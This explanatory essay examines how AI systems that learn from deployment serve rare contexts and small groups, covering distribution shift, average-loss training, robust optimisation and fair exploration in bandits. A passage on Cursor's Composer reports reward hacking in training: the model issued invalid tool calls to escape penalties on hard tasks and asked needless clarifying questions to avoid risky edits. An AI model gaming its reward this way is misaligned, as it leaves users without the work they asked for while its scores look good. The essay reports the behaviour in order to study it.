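# Who bears the risk when AI systems learn from deployment in rare environments

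## What does it mean for an AI system to learn from deployment, and what is a rare context?

Learning from deployment means improving an AI system with data, feedback or incident reports from its real use. A developer releases the system, watches what people do with it and where it goes wrong, and then changes it. Makers of driving software, clinical prediction tools, chat assistants and coding assistants all do some version of this, because test tracks and simulated patients are less varied than the real world. But developers can learn from a situation this way only after the system has encountered it, and the people in that situation live with the errors until the developer corrects them.

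DREDF, an American disability-rights organisation, describes a woman who moves her wheelchair backward by pushing with her feet and legs. A researcher friend of hers tested a driving model on images of her. The model did not register a person and indicated that the vehicle should proceed through the intersection, which would have meant hitting her. DREDF offers the story as anecdotal evidence, and it concerns a test on images, not a crash. Few pedestrians move as she does, so a fleet of cars would collect very little data on anyone like her. She did not choose to use the system, and if the developer relies on deployment to find the fault, a car must first encounter her, or someone like her, on a real road. This raises the question of who bears the risk in the meantime, how much of it, and for how long.

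### The cycle, step by step

One of the fullest public accounts of a fast learning cycle comes from a much safer setting, the code editor Cursor, whose built-in AI model, Composer, writes and edits software on a programmer's instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how the company retrains Composer on its users' reactions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model acts, a formula assigns the action a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward actions more likely. SpaceX has since bought the company, as Cursor (2026) announced in August, and the product became Grok Build at the end of November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

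Composer does most of its learning before release, in simulated coding sessions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a set of practice problems that "reflects the most common use cases", so the simulation already favors common tasks. Jackson and colleagues write that a programmer's computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the programmer is harder. Real-time RL avoids this problem by using real programmers.

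The cycle begins when Cursor releases a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, to users. Software in the editor then records what they do with the model's output, collecting in each round billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

Next the company turns those records into rewards. The arithmetic is easiest to see in an older Cursor system, Tab, which guesses a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

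0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward therefore makes a suggestion when acceptance is likely enough and otherwise shows nothing. With a more complicated reward on the same principle, Cursor trained a Tab model that made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Presumably a programmer working in an obscure language, where the model's guesses are poor, sees fewer suggestions than most. That is a mild way to lose out. A car has no equally harmless way of doing nothing.

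An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise its average reward. The method that Cursor used for Tab needs actions sampled from the version being trained. Once the weights change, the old records no longer meet this requirement. The only way to get new ones is to release the updated model and see how people react, so release is a step in training. For Tab, which handled over 400 million requests a day, a round of release and data collection took one and a half to two hours.

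Before Cursor releases a new Composer checkpoint, it runs several test suites to check for unexpected regressions. One of these, CursorBench, draws its tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The tasks are realistic but cover a narrow range of work, so a fault in a kind of work those engineers never do could go unnoticed unless another suite covers it. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts the cycle again. Each cycle takes about five hours.

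Cursor tested this process with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time and compares the results. For Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These are respectable gains for a process that can repeat several times a day, but they are averages over everyone in the test. Jackson and colleagues give no breakdown by programming language or type of project, so some small group of users may have seen no improvement or gotten a worse model.

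### When the reward goes wrong

The training twice led Composer into reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well without doing what the designers wanted. Composer has to issue a tool call in a set format to read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first discarded every example in which the call was invalid. Composer could therefore avoid a negative reward on a hard task it would probably fail by issuing an invalid call, and it learned to do so. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

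The other, subtler loophole was that Composer could avoid a penalty by asking the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and code it never wrote could not be penalized. Some clarifying questions are useful, but nothing in the formula ever made it better to stop asking, and the rate of editing would have dropped steeply without a correction. Cursor noticed the trend through its monitoring and changed the formula.

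Jackson and colleagues draw a fairly optimistic lesson. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and react badly, so every hack "essentially becomes a bug report". This is a reasonable argument for coding, because the person hurt by a bad answer is the same person whose reactions Cursor records, usually within an hour. Training on users' approval can also do harm, however, as chat assistants have shown. The argument does not apply to the woman in the wheelchair, who has no way to give feedback. Her case is more like the broken tool calls. While Cursor's pipeline dropped those failures from the data, training did nothing to discourage them.

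### Slower loops

Few developers retrain every five hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write that most other providers of language models train on fixed datasets or the work of paid labellers and release a new model every few months. Between releases, people do much of the learning. Cognition, which makes the rival editor Windsurf, gives a typical example. Users complained that a model kept reporting bugs in correct code when it could have checked by looking up the definition of a single variable. Engineers found that the model had no efficient tool for looking up definitions, built one, and retrained the model with it.

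The difference matters for unusual users, though it isn't obvious which loop they should prefer. In an automatic loop, a failure influences the model roughly in proportion to how often it appears in the logs. In the other loop, an engineer can read one alarming report and decide that it deserves a week's work. But someone has to send the report, someone has to take it seriously, and the faulty version may stay in use for months.

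Researchers are trying to automate more of the process. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, object that the usual model is a "static artifact" that gains nothing from its own use. In their method, a language model extracts written lessons from records of use, the developer trains those lessons into the weights, and the new version goes back to users. They tested it on two text games, which are very different from a hospital. RLinf, an open-source project, has built its own version of Cursor's loop. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* suggests trying the new model first on users who opt in, a simple form of staged release.

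Learning from deployment need not pull everyone toward the average, though. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, study small assistants that users run on their own machines. After each task the assistant gets one piece of feedback, and then its weights, its stored memory or both can change. Each assistant learns only from its own user's work, however unusual that work is. Jackson and colleagues are exploring a similar idea for Composer, with versions for particular organisations or kinds of work that differ from "the general distribution". Such versions help customers whose data the developer can group together, but pedestrians are not customers, and the developer cannot group their data in this way.

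### Rare contexts and the long tail

A rare context is a kind of user, place or situation that makes up a very small share of a system's use. The long tail is all the rare contexts taken together, and it accounts for a real share of use. If a system has 1,000 rare contexts and each is one encounter in 20,000, together they are 5% of encounters. At a million encounters a day, each context comes up 50 times and the long tail comes up 50,000 times.

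A context is rare here if it makes up a small share of the cases a system handles, even if it occurs many times. A context that appears in one of every 20,000 requests would still have given Tab 20,000 examples a day. A hospital that runs a prediction model on 10,000 patients a year would see an equally rare case about once every two years.

Rarity is also relative to the system. A fleet of cars rarely encounters the woman who pushes her wheelchair backward, but she is in that context every time she crosses a road, so she has no ordinary crossings to average out her risk.

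How to divide contexts is partly a choice, since any encounter is unique when described in enough detail (a Tuesday, light rain, a red umbrella). The contexts worth separating are those in which the system's error rate differs, and nobody has a full list of them before release.

### Four kinds of distribution shift

A system can fail in a rare context because its training data had too few examples of that context. It can also fail because of distribution shift, which means that the data it encounters in deployment differs from its training data. The standard definitions of distribution shift use *x* for the input, *y* for the outcome the system should predict, and *p*(*y* | *x*) for the probability of an outcome given an input.

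Under covariate shift, the inputs change, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs and then has to sort cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the image looks unlike anything in the training set.

With label shift, the frequency of the outcomes changes. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) adds the condition that cases with a given outcome look the same as before. For example, a test might detect 90% of sick patients and wrongly flag 10% of healthy ones. In a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have the disease, about 79% of the patients it flags are sick. In a general practice where 1% have it, about 8% are. The test and the disease are the same in both places, but a doctor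 who relies on positive results in the clinic would be wrong to do so in the general practice.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and outcome, *p*(*y* | *x*). *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives an example from traffic lights. A controller counts the cars in each lane, but when traffic patterns change, the same count can be followed by very different traffic over the next few minutes. A check for unusual inputs will not catch the problem because the input looks familiar.

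The mix of groups can also change, which is called sub-population shift. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines it by treating the data as a weighted sum of groups whose weights change while the groups stay the same. Suppose a driving system misjudges 1% of ordinary pedestrians and 30% of wheelchair users. Where one pedestrian in 10,000 uses a wheelchair, its average error is 1.003%. Near a rehabilitation hospital where one in 50 does, the average rises to 1.58%. The system looks worse to the developer, but the error rate for wheelchair users is 30% in both places.

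### Who carries the risk, and three ways to measure it

Users carry some of the risk, but they usually get something in return, and they can often complain or stop using the product. Third parties are people exposed to a system's errors who neither use nor operate it, such as pedestrians. A patient whose doctor consults a prediction model is in much the same position. Operators, such as hospitals and taxi fleets, risk losing money, staff time and their patients' or passengers' trust. Developers risk lawsuits, recalls and damage to their reputation. Only users, third parties and operators' own staff risk injury from the system's errors.

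People who argue about whether a system is "safe enough" often mean different quantities. Risk per encounter is the chance of harm in a single encounter with the system. Total harm is that chance multiplied by the number of encounters. Duration is how long the risk lasts before somebody fixes the fault. The table shows these quantities for the earlier system with a million encounters a day, under the arbitrary assumption that its developer needs to see ten harmful failures in a context before it can fix the cause.

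| | Encounters per day | Risk per encounter | Harms per day | Time to ten failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 950,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 | about 1 day |
| One rare context | 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 200 days |
| All 1,000 rare contexts | 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 200 days for each |

A person in the rare context faces a hundred times the risk per encounter, for about two hundred times as long. Yet a developer who ranks faults by harms per day will put the ordinary fault far ahead of any single rare one, 9.5 against 0.05. That ranking is correct for the pair, and misleads only because it lists a thousand rare faults separately when together they cause about five times as much harm as ordinary use. The real wait for a fix could be shorter than 200 days, since a fix for one context may help in others, or much longer if nobody records the failures.

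## Why does learning from use improve common situations first?

The 200-day wait in the last example assumed that the developer learns of every failure, but it usually hears about only a few. Suppose a system handles 10 million interactions a week, people report 1% of its failures, and the developer fixes a fault after receiving 30 reports of it.

A common context might make up 10% of use and have a failure rate of 1%. With a million interactions a week, it produces 10,000 failures and 100 reports, so the developer has its 30 reports in about two days. A rare context might make up 1 in 100,000 interactions and have a failure rate of 20%. It comes up 100 times a week and produces 20 failures and 0.2 reports, or one report every five weeks. At that rate, the developer gets its thirtieth report after about 150 weeks, or nearly three years.

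Both contexts go through 3,000 failures before the fix, because 30 reports at a 1% reporting rate means 3,000 failures, but those failures are spread over very different numbers of people. If a million people are in the common context once a week and a hundred people are in the rare one once a week, each person can expect 0.003 failures before the fix in the common context and 30 in the rare one. That is 10,000 times as many, because the risk per encounter in the rare context is 20 times higher and lasts 500 times as long.

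The example assumes that people in both contexts report failures at the same rate, that the developer recognises the 30 reports as one fault, and that nothing else improves the rare context in the meantime. The first assumption is probably the weakest, because the people who give feedback may not be typical. If people in the rare context report only 0.1% of failures, the wait grows to 1,500 weeks and the number of failures to 30,000.

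### Why average loss neglects small groups

Automatic training has no threshold of 30 reports, but it also favors common contexts. Developers train most models by empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the weights that give the lowest average loss (a measure of how bad an output is) on the training data. If group *k* makes up a share *α*ₖ of the data and has an average loss of *R*ₖ, the overall average is the sum of *α*ₖ*R*ₖ over all groups. If a group makes up 1% of the data, lowering its loss by 0.5 therefore lowers the overall average by only 0.005. Lowering everyone else's loss by 0.006 would reduce the average more, so if the two changes conflict, training will favor the majority.

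The result is low average error but high error for a small group, which *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) calls representation disparity. The paper's main example is a speech recogniser that works well overall but badly for people with minority accents.

Even a model large enough to fit all of its training data often faces this trade-off, because it relies on shortcuts. In Waterbirds, a standard test, a model sorts photographs of water birds from photographs of land birds. Most water birds appear in front of water, so the background is a good clue for most pictures but misleading for a duck in a forest. A model that relies on the background can still score well, because rare groups like the forest ducks contribute little to the average loss (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *ProME*).

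Longer training eventually lowers the loss on the exceptions too. However, Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, finds that fully trained models classify the ordinary pictures by a shared rule but fit the exceptions one by one. A fixed disturbance to the input changes the model's answer far more often on the exceptions than on the ordinary ones. A low training loss on a rare group can therefore mean that the model has more or less memorised the few members it saw, which doesn't help it much with new members.

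### How a small group can shrink further

People may also give up on a system that works badly for them, and the next version then trains on data with fewer of them in it. Hashimoto and colleagues model this in rounds. In each round the developer trains on data from the current users, the users experience some loss, and some of them leave. For group *k*,

*λ*ₖ(*t* + 1) = *λ*ₖ(*t*) · *ν*(*R*ₖ(*t*)) + *b*ₖ,

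where *λ*ₖ is the expected number of users, *ν*(*R*ₖ) is the fraction who stay when their average loss is *R*ₖ, and *b*ₖ is the number of newcomers. The function *ν* falls as the loss rises. The group's share of the next round's data is its number of users divided by the total:

*α*ₖ(*t* + 1) = *λ*ₖ(*t* + 1) / Σⱼ *λ*ⱼ(*t* + 1).

Even with fixed error rates, departures can distort the data a good deal. Suppose the fraction of a group's users who leave each round equals the group's error rate, *R*. If *b* newcomers join each round, the group's size settles at *λ* = *b*/*R*, where departures match arrivals. With 1,000 newcomers a round, a group with a 10% error rate settles at 10,000 users, and a group with a 50% error rate settles at 2,000. The badly served group ends up as one sixth of the data, even though equally many people from each group tried the system.

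Retraining can make this worse. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups started at the same size, and the model had similarly high accuracy for both. Random fluctuations left one group slightly smaller, and training then favored the larger one. After about 300 rounds, accuracy for the smaller group was falling rapidly in most runs.

In a toy example, a system has to give everyone the same number, *θ*. Half the users want −1, half want 1, and the loss is the squared distance between *θ* and what the user wants. The average loss is lowest at *θ* = 0, where everyone has a loss of 1. The fraction of users who stay is *e*^(−loss), so about 37% of each group returns, and equal numbers of newcomers replace the rest. This outcome is fair and would last as long as the groups stayed exactly equal.

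They won't. Hashimoto and colleagues derive a condition for when a small imbalance grows. It compares a measure of how strongly a change in the groups' shares moves their losses, which is 4 in this case, with a threshold that depends on how users respond to loss:

2(1 − *e*⁻¹)*e* ≈ 3.4.

Since 4 is above 3.4, the fair solution is unstable. If one group is 1% above its balanced size and the other is 1% below, the best average answer moves from 0 to 0.01. The larger group's loss falls to about 0.98, so slightly more of its members stay, and its 1% lead grows to 1.1% in the next round and 1.2% in the one after. Eventually the system gives the larger group almost exactly what it wants, and everyone in the other group has a loss close to 4.

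The result depends on how readily people leave. If they leave sooner, so that the fraction who stay is *e*^(−2 × loss), the same arithmetic shrinks the 1% lead to 0.7%, because most users in any round are newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers from both groups. But if the loss is the plain distance instead of its square, the best answer jumps to the larger group's preference as soon as one group is larger, and no pattern of user behavior makes the fair solution stable. So the spiral can happen but is not inevitable, and a developer would need to know how its own users respond to errors to tell whether it is in one.

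In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) prove that if a larger share of the data always improves one group's retention and worsens the other's, a group's share will keep falling once it starts to fall. Several common fairness rules fail to stop this, including giving both groups the same rate of positive decisions. A rule helps only if it equalises whatever makes people stay. For example, equal accuracy will not keep borrowers who leave a lender because it turns them down.

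These models concern users, who can leave. A pedestrian can't opt out of traffic in the same way, so this mechanism doesn't create a spiral for the woman who pushes her wheelchair backward, but her share of the data is tiny from the start.

### Training against the worst reweighting

Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) as a remedy. In DRO, an imaginary opponent can give some training examples more weight and others less, within a fixed budget. The developer trains the model to minimise its loss under the worst weighting the opponent could choose. If some group has a high loss, the opponent will put more weight on its examples, so training has to deal with them. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to the group, which is a great advantage for systems such as speech recognisers, whose developers rarely have a record of their users' accents.

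In practice, this means ignoring every example whose loss is below a cut-off and minimising the average squared amount by which the other losses exceed it. The developer can find the cut-off by search.

The budget is a limit on the chi-squared distance between the original data and the reweighted data. If every example starts with a weight of 1, this distance is the average squared change in weight. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a budget, or radius, of

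(1/share − 1)²

is enough to cover a group with a given share of the data. For a 20% group this is (5 − 1)² = 16. For a 1% group it is (100 − 1)² = 9,801.

This bound is larger than necessary. Moving all the weight onto a group takes a distance of only 1/share − 1, which is 4 for the 20% group and 99 for the 1% group. With either formula, though, a budget large enough to cover a small group also lets the opponent put the weight on other examples. A budget of 99 lets it put all the weight on any 1% of the examples, and 9,801 lets it put all the weight on about 0.01%. The worst 0.01% of a speech dataset may well be mislabelled recordings and people talking while eating, and the developer would be training the model mainly for those. For the context in the opening example, which accounts for 1 in 100,000 interactions, even 1/share − 1 gives 99,999.

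The method looks much better on clean data. In the simulated task, DRO still achieved 75% accuracy for a group that had shrunk to 1%. But Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that noise substantially loosens their guarantee, and that an attacker could create bad data that resembles a minority group. They also consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, where the group it protects may not be the one that has suffered discrimination.

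They tested it with people in a text autocomplete task. They took 366,361 tweets, which earlier researchers had sorted by estimated demographic group into African-American English and Standard American English, and built training sets that were 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% African-American English. For each mix, they trained one simple next-word predictor to minimize average loss and another with DRO. A thousand crowdworkers each retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects with the help of one of the ten predictors, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers then used these answers in their equations to simulate many rounds.

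With DRO, median satisfaction for the minority dialect rose from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention rose from 0.7 to 0.85, while both fell slightly for the majority dialect. If retention stays constant, a group settles at *b*/(1 − retention) users, where *b* is the number of new users who join each round, so raising retention from 0.7 to 0.85 would double the group's eventual size.

This is decent evidence that the choice of training objective can matter to users, and weaker evidence for the spiral itself. No one in the experiment left a service, and the workers retyped tweets in an assigned dialect that may not have been their own. Surprisingly, satisfaction under DRO was higher for the minority dialect than for the majority dialect. The workers' comments suggested that they valued completed slang more than completed common words, so the loss was a somewhat poor measure of what people wanted.

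### What later methods have achieved

Later researchers mostly gave up some of the generality of DRO to make the problem easier. Group DRO requires a group label for each training example and minimises the loss of the worst-performing group. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer of a trained network, using a small set with equal numbers from each group. Just Train Twice needs no group labels for the training set. It trains a first model, treats the examples that model gets wrong as a stand-in for the rare groups, and trains a second model with more weight on those examples.

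These methods can greatly improve results on the standard tests. Kumar used the fragile examples described earlier to rebalance the Waterbirds training data without group labels, raising worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. With true group labels, accuracy was 85.8%. Wang and colleagues report an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0% across three tests, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels. Their method doesn't use group labels in the main training stage, but it still uses a labelled validation set, the data that developers hold back for choosing between models.

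That requirement is hard to meet in practice. Delzer and Bender (2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*) compared five methods on image tasks with little data and very few minority examples, conditions they consider realistic for medicine. Labelling groups by hand is often infeasible, and the automatic tool they tried worked poorly. The validation sets also had too few minority examples to choose reliably between models. The most consistent of the five methods adds altered copies of the training images to break the shortcut. They also note that several independent comparisons have found that ordinary average-loss training matches or beats the special methods, so gains reported in a single paper deserve some caution.

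A developer who monitors only average accuracy may never notice this. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compares ways of balancing the data, such as dropping surplus examples or repeating scarce ones, on two image datasets, Waterbirds and a set of celebrity photographs. The choice of method greatly affected accuracy in the worst-performing group but barely changed average accuracy.

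All these tests also have an advantage that a real developer lacks, which is that somebody has already decided what the groups are.

### Does general ability carry over to rare contexts?

The best argument against this concern is that a system doesn't have to learn each context separately. A driving model that gets better at judging distance should also get better at judging the distance to a wheelchair. If this kind of transfer is strong, data from common situations also improves performance in rare ones, and data from the rare ones matters much less.

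Suppose that, in the opening example, general progress halves the rare context's failure rate every year. After 150 weeks, the rate would have fallen from 20% to about 2.7%. Over all future time, the context would produce about 1,500 failures and 15 reports. The developer would never reach its threshold of 30 reports, and the fault would fade without anyone working on it.

Some of the evidence supports this. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 language models with different amounts of computing power and measured how the gaps between subjects and groups changed with scale. With one training set, loss on humanities questions was 29% higher than on science and technology questions at the smallest scale, but the gap was within 5% at the largest.

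Predictions improved for every variety of English, but the gap with American English narrowed for Canada, stayed roughly flat for Singapore and widened for Nigeria and Sri Lanka. Across ten varieties, the trend in this gap correlated strongly (0.82 to 0.84) with the number of English speakers online when linguists collected the samples. The models were small by current standards, and predicting text well does not guarantee that a model is useful to a Nigerian user. Still, the pattern looks a lot like an effect of who supplies the data.

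This kind of gap can widen even when everyone is better off, because Held and colleagues measure it as a ratio. If errors fall from 20% to 5% for one group and from 30% to 10% for another, the second group's error rate rises from 1.5 times the first group's to twice it, even though it is a third of what it was. People who disagree about whether scale "solves" the problem may be looking at different measures, some at the ratio and others at each group's own error rate.

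More capable models have reduced some gaps without closing them. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) takes questions that models answered correctly in Standard American English and rewrites them in other varieties of English. On a broad knowledge test, switching to Singaporean English lowered the score of the small model Gemma 2B by 21.5 percentage points and that of the stronger GPT-4o-mini by 11.2, though both models are now old. Increasing model size alone doesn't reliably reduce the gaps. In *Ticket-Bench* (2025), which tests AI agents in several languages, larger models performed more evenly across languages in some model families and less evenly in others.

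The most informative recent test is *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a set of more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries, mostly from local exams, each paired with an English translation. The pairing makes it possible to separate errors caused by poor command of the language from errors caused by missing knowledge. All four commercial models tested did better on average in the original language than in English, which suggests that language is no longer the main obstacle for these models, though errors in the machine translations may explain some of the difference. Most of the open-weight models, which anyone can download, still did better in English, and *INCLUDE-2.0* found no reliable evidence that this gap is smaller in larger open-weight models.

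The commercial models did worse on local knowledge, scoring 14.5 points lower on facts recorded mainly in local sources than on widely documented facts about a region. For 13.6% of the regional questions, the models as a whole did no better than chance in either language. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest share of these. We would expect this pattern if skills transfer but facts do not. A model can apply grammar and reasoning from common cases to a rare one, but it cannot use them to work out the name of a local instrument that never appeared in its training data. Transfer should also be weak where the right answer to a familiar question is different, as with speed limits in two countries that share a language.

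Better average performance can also go with worse performance for many people. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays and tested them on images from a hospital system they had not seen. Models that were more accurate on familiar data were generally more accurate on the new images too, with a correlation of 0.86. But on a subset of 55,000 images, about 77% of the new data, models that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.60. Patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs were among those affected.

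The researchers found this subset by searching for a negative correlation, so its size is a worst case. But they checked the result on models not used in the search, and random subsets showed no such reversal. In another dataset, of drawings and photographs, the effect was confined to about 6% of the images. So transfer from common cases is usually positive on average, but it can still be negative for a large group.

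Developers can help models handle unfamiliar failures by training them on a wider variety of failures. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that two models that process images and text handled unfamiliar kinds of shortcut better when their training covered more kinds. But their accuracy on ordinary images fell, so a developer who cares mainly about average accuracy has a reason not to train this way.

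Suppose that in the opening example, partial transfer from general progress cuts the rare context's failure rate from 20% to 10%, and progress then stalls because the remaining failures depend on something local. People benefit because each encounter is half as risky, but reports also arrive half as often. The developer therefore needs 300 weeks instead of 150 to collect 30 reports, and people in the rare context still experience 3,000 failures before the fix.

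## When a system must experiment to learn, which users bear the cost?

In the examples so far, the developer waited for failures to happen. Some systems instead cause a few of their own failures by trying options that may turn out to be bad. A news site shows some readers an untested headline, and a doctor in a clinical trial gives some patients an untested drug. Whoever gets a bad headline or drug is worse off, while the information gained mostly helps other people. The rule for choosing options determines who gets the bad ones, so the developer could in principle distribute them differently.

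### Bandits and regret

Mathematicians call this the bandit problem, after an old nickname for slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts, plays one at a time, and sees only the result of the machine just played. Each turn, the gambler can either play the machine that looks best so far, which is called exploitation, or play one of uncertain value to learn about it, which is called exploration.

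*Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* (Berry, 2025) gives a small medical example. Two treatments have unknown success rates, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and four patients arrive one after another. Suppose treatment 1 works for the first patient and fails for the second. The best guess for its success rate is now 50%, the same as for the untried treatment 2. The third patient has no reason to prefer either one, but the doctor should choose treatment 2 because its result will be more useful in treating the fourth patient.

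Regret is how much worse an action does than the best one available, added up over everyone the system serves. A doctor who knew the success rates of both treatments would cure two thirds of patients on average. Without that knowledge, the best strategy cures 55.6% of patients in a population of four and 64.9% in a population of a hundred. Regret per patient is therefore about 0.11 cures in the smaller population and less than 0.02 in the larger one.

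### Why the cheapest policy can be unfair

Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, study how the losses from experimenting are divided among groups of users. Their simplest example has three options and two groups, A and B, that arrive equally often. Both groups can use option 1, only A can use option 2, and only B can use option 3. Suppose the options have average values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the system knows the last two in advance. It has to test option 1 to learn that this option is worse than the others. Each test loses 0.1 on average if the user is from A, and 0.4 if the user is from B.

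The groups also need different numbers of tests. If single results vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1, ruling out an option that is worse by Δ takes about

(2/Δ²) · ln *T*

tests over a long run of *T* rounds. A small gap takes more tests because it is harder to see through the noise. The logarithm is there because the system has to keep rechecking, though less and less often, in case early bad luck hid a good option. Over about 22,000 rounds, ln *T* is 10, so A needs 2,000 tests and B needs 125.

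| | Tests by A | Tests by B | A's regret | B's regret | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 2,000 | 125 | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Shared results, least total regret | 2,000 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Shared results, Nash solution | 1,938 | 62 | 194 | 25 | 219 |

When the groups share results, A's 2,000 tests are more than enough for B, and they also add the least regret per test. The policy with the least total regret therefore assigns all the testing to A. A's regret is the same as if B did not exist, while B's falls from 50 to zero.

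Baek and Farias prove this generally in their model. If one group's best option is worse than every other group's best option, that group gains nothing from sharing under any policy that minimises total regret in the long run. They call an outcome unfair when some group gains nothing. A is no worse off than it would be alone, so "unfair" here means that A provides useful information and gets nothing for it.

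A system can leave most of the testing to group A without anyone designing it to. A standard bandit algorithm, upper confidence bound (UCB), scores each option by its average result so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus grows slowly with time and shrinks each time the option is tested. Whenever option 1's score rises above 0.6, the next person from group A tests it and the score drops again. The score almost never reaches 0.9, the level at which someone from group B would test it. In a simulation of a similar problem, B's regret had practically stopped growing after about 200 of 3,000 rounds.

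Which group does the testing depends on how good its best option is, not on its size. But the required number of tests is the same for a group of any size, so testing takes up a larger share of a small group's encounters. If A makes up half of all rounds, 2,000 tests are about 18% of its encounters, compared with about 45% if it makes up a fifth.

A rare group can also be the one that benefits. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018) show in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* that someone who can see other people's results may be able to keep their own regret below a fixed limit, however long the process runs. Sometimes exploration burdens no one. If option 1 were the best one for A, A would use it all the time anyway, and B would learn its value from A's results.

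### The Nash bargaining solution

To define a fairer split, Baek and Farias borrow from the theory of bargaining. They measure each group's gain as the regret it saves compared with learning alone. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash set out four conditions for a fair agreement:

- No other agreement would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.
- People in identical positions get identical gains.
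- Changing the units in which someone's gains are measured does not change the agreement.
- Removing options that nobody would have chosen does not change the agreement either.

Nash proved that only one solution meets all four, which is the one that maximises the product of the gains.

In the example, let *q* be B's share of the 2,000 tests. A then saves 200*q* and B saves 50 − 800*q*. The product of these savings is largest at *q* = 1/32, so B does about 3% of the tests. Each test burdens B four times as much as A, and B would have needed only 125 tests on its own, so the split is less odd than it may look with A doing 97% of the work. Each group gets half of the largest gain it could have without leaving the other worse off than it would be alone.

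Total regret rises from 200 to about 219, or 9%. Baek and Farias use a harsher measure, the price of fairness, which is the share of the savings from cooperation that the fair policy gives up. Cooperation could have saved 50 and now saves about 31, so the price is 37.5%. They prove that with *G* groups it is never more than

1 − *r*(2√*G* − 1)/*G*,

where *r* is the smallest of the groups' maximum possible gains divided by the largest. If all the groups could gain equally (*r* = 1), the limit is 9% for two groups, 25% for four and 81% for a hundred. So the guarantee is weak for a long tail of many groups.

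Actual prices can be much lower. In random problems where each group could use about half of ten options, the median price fell from 7.3% with three groups to 1.5% with fifty. But in problems where one group could use every option and each of the others just two, the median rose from 33% to 52% over the same increase in groups.

Another standard of fairness is to minimise the regret of the worst-off group, as Blanchard and Goyal (2025) do in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*. Cooperation cuts each group's worst-case regret to about a tenth when a hundred groups share all their options, but doesn't help when they share none. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (2026) looks at fairness between successive rounds instead of between groups. It proves that strong protection for the worst rounds reduces overall performance under any algorithm, and that this loss grows with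 the number of options.

### The warfarin study

Baek and Farias also applied their method to warfarin, a blood thinner. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and a wrong one can be dangerous. They used records of 5,700 patients from nine countries, whose doctors had found the right dose by trial and error. From these records, they calculated the long-run regret of a system that would choose a low, medium or high dose for each new patient and learn from the result. No patient received a dose from the algorithm. The regret figures below are proportional to the expected number of extra wrong choices.

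| Group | Regret if learning alone | Saved under least total regret | Saved under Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race A | 25.6 | 23.7 | 25.6 |
| Race B | 74.8 | 69.2 | 49.4 |
| Race C | 78.6 | 7.6 | 24.6 |
| All races | 179.1 | 100.4 | 99.6 |
| Under 70 | 164.7 | 13.1 | 15.4 |
| 70 and over | 78.0 | 54.9 | 48.7 |
| Both age groups | 242.8 | 68.0 | 64.1 |

Under the policy with the largest total savings, patients of race C gained little from other groups' data. The Nash solution more than tripled their savings, mostly by reducing race B's, and total savings fell by only 0.8%. When patients were grouped by age, the Nash solution raised the under-70s' savings by only 18% and reduced total savings by 5.7%.

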